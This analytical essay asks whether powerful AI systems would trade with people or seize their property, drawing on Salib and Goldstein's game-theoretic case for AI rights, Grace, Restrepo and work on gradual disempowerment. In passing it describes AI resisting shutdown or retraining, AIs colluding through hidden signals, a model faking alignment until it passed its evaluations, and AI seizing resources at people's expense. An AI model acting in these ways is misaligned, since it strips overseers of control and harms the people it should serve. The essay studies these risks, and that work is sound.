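Even if ten equally powerful AI systems kept each other in check, they could agree to take what people own and divide it among themselves.

People have taken other groups' property while respecting property within their own group. In 1832, the state of Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but soldiers drove the Cherokee out in 1838. The courts that protected the new owners' titles did not prevent the Cherokee from losing their land.

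The philosopher David Hume argued in 1751 that if we lived alongside rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and they could own no property. On this view, property rights are an arrangement among parties who can hurt each other, so people would lose these rights once they could no longer hurt much more powerful AI systems.

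The best reason for AI systems to trade is that they need secure property too, and a seizure would set a precedent. Suppose ten AI systems own 9 units of property each and people together own 10. If the systems divide the human share equally, each ends up with 10. But if the seizure creates more than a 10% chance that a system will later lose everything in the same way, it does better by keeping its 9. Each system has some reason to want a rule that protects weak owners, because six of the ten could next take the property of the other four, and any of them could soon be obsolete.

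This argument works better for small holdings than for large ones. If people own only 1% of everything, each system gains so little by taking it that a 1% risk is enough to deter it. If people own half of everything, each system can double its wealth from 5 to 10, so only a risk above 50% would deter it.

The systems might also find a way to remove the risk. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to prove that they will never turn on fellow members, which people cannot do. The precedent would then apply only to people. The Foresight Institute warns that AI agents could out-cooperate humans because they are better able to make binding commitments.

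They could also plan in secret. The same chapter describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out what it meant.

People could make their property harder to seize on its own by mixing it with that of AI systems. If AI systems own shares in the same companies as people and rely on the same registers and courts, attacking people's titles would put the AI systems' own titles in doubt. But a coalition of AI systems could copy the registers and delete the human entries, so mixing property would not rule out seizure.

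### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher who also helped develop the A-corp proposal, want to change the incentives before AI systems become that strong. They focus on systems that can reason strategically and are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals people do not want. These systems also have "moderate" power, which means people can no longer control them reliably but a conflict would still be risky for the AI.

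Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old system has reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals after being shut down or retrained. It also has reason to disable anyone who would help the developer, including the government. The risk of retaliation is an externality, because the developer gets the benefit of the shutdown while everyone bears the risk.

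Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between people and AI systems. In the game, people can "attack" an AI system by, for example, shutting it down or retraining it.

| | People leave AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

These are the two dealers' payoffs multiplied by a thousand, so attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure depends on the assumption that striking first is an advantage.

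In this model, threatening an AI with punishment does not deter it if it already expects to be shut down. A peace treaty also fails, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover.

Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted works only with some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the law lets people make an AI work for them but limits how badly they can treat it. An obedient AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI must still get at least 1,000 to obey, which leaves people at most 2,999. They would then rather leave it alone, so no version of the right can satisfy both sides. People also give up something every day under such a right, so an AI would have reason to expect them to repeal it.

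Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the parties can keep making deals until one of them attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

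That calculation gives a deal in the distant future the same weight as one today. If each deal instead counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.01 = 300. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more deals are necessary, but more deals can bring the total above 5,000 only if each has more than 99.94% of the weight of the one before. With one deal a day, this means the two sides must expect less than about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of deals, which would make the condition much easier to meet. The result therefore depends on how much trade there would be compared with what an AI could seize.

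Peace also requires trust, because attacking remains the best response to an expected attack even when trade is worth more than 5,000. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000, an AI should choose it only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to be peaceful too. If it is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights early would signal that people intend to cooperate.

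There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade and war also find that countries that trade more fight less, though some find the opposite.

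All of this evidence concerns parties who need each other and can hurt each other. One of Salib and Goldstein's historical cases shows that when one side is defenceless, seizure can be best for the group that carries it out even if peace would be best for society as a whole. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their property. This damaged Portugal's trade, because foreigners could not recover loans from merchants in prison, but the Inquisition kept what it took and used it to find more victims.

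### Rights that make AI systems stronger

An AI that can own property can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Rights might therefore keep the peace only until the AI is strong enough to win easily, and people would have given up their chance to fight it while it was weaker.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems whether or not those systems have rights, and a system that could defeat people without effort doesn't need rights. In their model, withholding rights from the systems in between leads to conflict, so granting rights at worst delays that conflict.

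That reply depends heavily on conflict being nearly certain if AIs have no rights. Suppose people would lose an early conflict half the time, and an AI with rights has a 40% chance of becoming strong enough to attack later and be sure of winning. If an early conflict is certain without rights, granting them lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%. If an early conflict is only 60% likely, withholding rights carries a 30% risk, so granting them, at 40%, is more dangerous. Nobody has reliable estimates of any of these numbers.

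Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. It could require them to report how they use their computing power, and it would not give them general rights to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Such penalties are possible because an AI with property and future contracts has something to lose.

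But someone has to detect violations and collect the penalties. The duties work best while people are still strong, and an AI gains more by secretly breaking them the closer it is to overpowering everyone.

Salib and Goldstein nevertheless think it is safer to grant rights too early than too late. They argue that if an AI tried to take over and failed, people would unite against it, and its legal rights would hardly stop them. But that response would not protect people if the first attempt succeeded.

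### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this misunderstands why we don't. Ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks inside walls and chasing pests away from crops. We can't get these services by force, because killing ants only gets us their dirt and a few crumbs.

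A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. Judging by how fast one species strips a carcass, such a colony could move about 70 grams a day, more than the amount she guesses is dropped on the floor of a small cafeteria. A person charges about $35 an hour for light cleaning, so the ants would be a bargain. But we cannot tell them what we want or what we would pay, and an ant may not remember an agreement five minutes later.

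AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle to trade would not apply. They would not need to share all their ideas with us, since even a simple request to move out of the way can leave both sides better off than a fight. Grace concludes that weakness alone does not make a creature useless.

She also concedes that people could eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. Ants can do things we cannot, while AI systems may at some point do everything that people can. Grace points out that this need not happen at the same time as AI systems become very powerful, so people might keep many niche uses for a while. But an AI that can defeat every government has probably mastered most of the skills needed to run an economy without people. Which comes first is an empirical question, and it matters a great deal for peace. (People may also have something to sell when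 AI systems are better at every task, because of comparative advantage, which belongs with the question of wages.)

A powerful agent may still take from weaker ones that are useful and able to talk. A café owner who could hire an ant colony for $5 a day might build a car park on its nest if the land were worth more to her than the ants' work. Warning the ants to leave first would be kinder than burying them. But offering to spare them if they give up their nest is a threat, and they would be worse off than if she had never wanted the land.

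### Goals that leave no room for people

An AI may gain more by taking than by trading when it wants something that people need to survive. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that values only the discovery of prime numbers. If a shortage of computer chips limits its progress, it can benefit from paying people to maintain its servers, because people do not need advanced chips to live. But if a shortage of energy limits it, the energy that keeps a worker alive could run more chips instead. If the AI can also maintain the servers more efficiently than people can, it gains by taking the power stations and letting people starve.

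They reply that a more capable AI may also be better at removing shortages. For instance, it might build fusion reactors and have plenty of energy, so that chips become the limit. This is possible, but an AI that can use any amount of energy may build more chips until energy runs short again.

People could also make seizure less attractive by threatening to destroy what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. Losing those chips would hurt an AI badly but people much less, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. The system would not have to work every time, because even a chance of losing the chips raises *C*. But a false alarm would cripple chip production needlessly, and an AI could disable the system first or wait until it had enough chips in reserve.

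If an AI gains more from human extinction than people could ever offer it, trade offers no protection, so *p* has to stay low. The Foresight Institute says we need not worry about the goals of future intelligences as long as they pursue them in a voluntary world with many powers. That claim depends heavily on security, and even perfectly secure software would not stop an AI from persuading an operator to open a door or paying someone to build a weapon. It seems safer to care about AI systems' goals as well, since an AI that values human life has a reason to leave people alone even when it could win.

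### Evidence from agents that cannot seize anything

The recent experiments with AI agents provide almost no evidence about this choice. In CoopEval and Chupilkin's markets, for example, software enforced the rules and the agents could not override it, which effectively sets *p* to zero.

Researchers could build simulations in which one agent can overpower the others and take everything, then vary the odds that a takeover succeeds, the damage it would do, and how useful the weaker agents are. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* does part of this by giving one agent the right to seize a shared pool. Such tests could reveal agents that readily take what they can, but good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because a system that plans to seize power later has good reason to trade honestly while it is weak. Salib and Goldstein describe a study in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned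 version of Claude, which decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations.

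## Would people keep a share of what AI agents produce?

Suppose AI systems respect people's property and every exchange is voluntary. People could still end up poor if AI systems do every job better than they can. Economists often answer this worry with *comparative advantage*, an idea David Ricardo applied to trade between countries in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some tasks than in others.

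In the table, the AI is a hundred times faster than the person at designs but only ten times faster at reports.

| | Designs in an hour | Reports in an hour | What one report costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 design |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 design |

The person and the AI both gain at any exchange rate between 0.1 and 1 design per report. At half a design per report, the person can write ten reports in an hour and trade them for five designs, when she could have made only one herself. The AI spends three minutes making those five designs and receives ten reports that would have taken it six minutes to write.

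### When owners can copy AI labour

The AI in this example buys reports because its time is limited and writing them itself would leave less time for designs. But suppose its owner can start another copy for *c* an hour. A report then costs *c*/100 to produce, and competition between owners pushes its price down to about that level. The person's ten reports earn her *c*/10 an hour. If a copy costs $2 an hour, she earns 20 cents an hour. If she needs $10 an hour to live on, a copy would have to cost at least $100 an hour.

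Ricardo's argument still holds, and she does better by trading than by refusing to trade. A design also costs *c*/100, so one report now buys one design, which is the best price for her in the whole range. She gets ten designs for an hour's work instead of one. But comparative advantage doesn't show that she can live on what she earns. She needs food and a place to live, and 20 cents may not buy much of either.

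*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* notes that the model is consistent with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage. Small frictions can reduce wages that low to zero. If a copy that costs $2 an hour needs six minutes to check the person's ten reports, the checking costs 20 cents, and nobody has a reason to hire her.

### What economists expect to happen to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all useful work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do her work. Output grows with the supply of computing power while wages stay under this limit, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

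Restrepo explains why AI systems would take on every essential job, even though Ricardo's example might suggest that they would leave some to people. Suppose every product needs one design and one report, and people write all the reports. As AI systems make more designs, the limited number of reports holds back the whole economy, so AI systems start writing reports as well. People may keep work that the economy doesn't need in order to grow, such as hospitality or live performance. Their wages would still be below the cost of automating that work, because otherwise someone would automate it.

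Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Otherwise, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. This is consistent with the wage of 20 cents because the proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. AI would then make food and housing cheap too, so even very low wages would buy, on average, at least as much as wages do now.

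The proof fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. Suppose a farmer rents a field for 20 a day and grows food worth 60, which leaves her 40. A data centre company then offers the landowner 70 for the field. The farmer can't match that, because her crop is worth only 60. If she owned the field, she could rent it out for 70 and be better off than before. Restrepo points out that wages and income from land would still rise in total, and expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. But many people own no land and have only their labour to sell, so they could still end up worse off.

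Wages also depend on how scarce computing is. Using a 2023 estimate for computers, Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If an AI needed as much computing as a brain to replace a worker, computing could stay expensive for years after AI learned to do every job, and wages could stay high. But AI may need far less computing than a brain for most jobs, and Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

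In Restrepo's model, scarce computing also makes wages change gradually, as companies automate one task after another. If computing is plentiful and companies are waiting only for better algorithms, a worker's pay drops suddenly once AI can do the last task that needed her skill.

In the shorter term, workers' share of income can fall while their wages rise. If output grows from 100 to 300 and the workers' share drops from 60% to 30%, total wages rise from 60 to 90. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would still raise average wages, though some sectors could lose. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise if AI complements workers and fall if it is a perfect substitute for them, but the labour share falls in both cases.

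The labour share falls only if companies readily replace workers when machines become cheaper. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that, by most estimates, they do not. But those estimates may be a poor guide to AI, because most machines so far have needed people to run them.

Some customers may insist on a human nurse or musician. Restrepo doubts that this would protect many jobs, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor. But if customers specifically want a human, no amount of computing can replace that worker, and the limit on her wage disappears. Her customers would still need money to pay her. People who own only their labour could sell services such as concerts to each other, but they would also have to buy energy from companies that may not want those services.

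### Would institutions still serve people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence, and eventually their livelihoods, without any AI trying to seize power. Institutions, it argues, serve people partly because they need them. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Governments have paid for schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order.

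If AI systems did all this work, institutions would have less reason to care what people want. Similarly, *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil, depend less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

Each step towards this outcome can be a voluntary deal that benefits both sides. A company that replaces its managers with AI may serve its customers better, and competitors that keep their managers may go out of business. Companies that grow rich this way can then lobby against rules that would slow the process.

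Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live better than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would make people depend on a state that no longer needs them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but someone who lives entirely on a state payment has no other income if it stops.

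*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people who lose their wages can still have an income, because they own the capital. If AI systems earned wages, copying them would push those wages down towards running costs, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. On this view, economic power would probably end up with a small group of people, while the rest lost influence. The post guesses that all humans losing power, even though developers have solved technical alignment, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people have time to understand a gradual problem and respond.

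*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people, those people would keep much of their influence.

The reply about capital gives a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power. But it will not reassure people who own no capital, and according to the post, only a small fraction of humans would own any. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI would entrench existing powers and weaken society's incentive to care about people. People without capital would then depend on the government being willing to tax those who own it.

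Norway offers some hope, since it has a large income from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still relies on taxes from its workers. Having more time to respond helps less if people lose bargaining power as the problem becomes clear; for example, a general strike would achieve little in an economy that doesn't need workers.

### Changing what people own

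Wages may not be enough to live on, so several proposals would give people something else to trade with. Each proposal needs an authority that can do things no market will do by itself.

| Proposal | What each person receives | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Credits to bid for computing and other shared resources | Obtain the resources, and stop people from collecting credits twice |
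| Shares in AI capital | A fixed fraction of AI profits | Buy or take the shares, and decide whether people may sell them |
| Public dividend | A regular payment | Collect the money and keep paying it out |
| Advance agreement to share large gains | More than they have now | Make the winners keep the agreement |

**Equal budgets.** Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a currency that their AI agents would spend at auctions. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result passes Dworkin's *envy test* if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money.

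Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each receive 100 credits to spend in an auction of 100 hours of computing and 20 priority slots, which move a job to the front of the queue. Ana and Chloe want only computing, while Ben and Dev want only slots. At one credit an hour, Ana and Chloe would together ask for 200 hours, so the price rises to two credits and they get 50 hours each. The slots sell for 10 credits each, so Ben and Dev get 10 each. An equal split would have given everyone 25 hours and five slots. The auction gives each person twice as much of what they want, and nobody would prefer anyone else's share to their own.

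If Ana starts with 300 credits instead, the price of an hour rises to 4. Ana gets 75 hours and Chloe only 25, so Chloe envies Ana and the auction fails the test.

But equal budgets do not guarantee equal results. If Ana's agent gets twice as much done in an hour as Chloe's, the original auction still passes the envy test because both have 50 hours, but Ana gets twice the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues accept that stronger agents may use resources better and bid better, much as Opus got better prices than Haiku in Project Deal. They add that people without agents would need some other arrangement.

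To supply the auction with computing hours, an authority would also have to buy them from the companies that own the data centres, tax those companies or require them to contribute. Chloe could use the credits to help pay her rent only if she could resell what she buys with them.

**Shares and dividends.** Restrepo mentions spreading the income from computing through a universal income, or by treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Suppose AI capital earns 900 a year in a community of ten people. A 20% public stake would pay each person 18. If AI income grew tenfold, the payment would rise to 180, while a universal income fixed at 18 would stay the same.

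People can lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold the vouchers cheaply because they needed cash. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop someone from selling a share to pay for an operation.

A public dividend depends on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote against politicians who cut the dividend, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that such votes could carry less weight in the future.

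**Sharing very large gains.** In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, cooperation would be a safer way to become better off than fighting over shares, and that people could aim for futures that nearly everyone prefers to the present.

Suppose two companies each own 50 units of wealth, and new technology will raise the total from 100 to 100,000. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to a company's owner. An even split takes each owner from 50 to 50,000, which is three tenfold steps. Grabbing 90% of the total would be worth 3.26 steps. If a failed attempt leaves the owner with 50, trying to grab 90% is worse than splitting evenly when the chance of failure is above about 8%. Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that conflict could cause enormous losses,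 and that people are more likely to support an outcome they see as reasonably fair.

The argument is much weaker for an owner or AI that values the last unit of wealth as much as the first, and so would accept a 44% chance of failure in the same situation. Someone who wants power over others is also hard to satisfy with abundance alone, because power depends on having more than others do. Some goods, such as land near London, would not increase a thousandfold even if computing or manufactured goods did.

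Large gains make it easier to be generous, but they don't ensure a fair division. The first company could double the second's present wealth by giving it 100, or 0.1% of the new total, and keep the rest. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists the likely degree of economic concentration among the important questions that Drexler says little about.

Growth may also leave out people who start with nothing. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* observes that each party's gains from trade typically depend on what it started with, and suggests that this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth is growing fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 units of wealth and Bob with 1, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, Bob ends up with 1,000 and has little reason to complain that Alice has 2,000. But Carol, who owns nothing and can't live on her wages, has no wealth to grow unless somebody gives her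 a first share.

AI owners have the most reason to agree to such a share before they know which of them will come out ahead, because it also insures them against losing. Carol is in a stronger position to ask for it while companies and governments still need her work.
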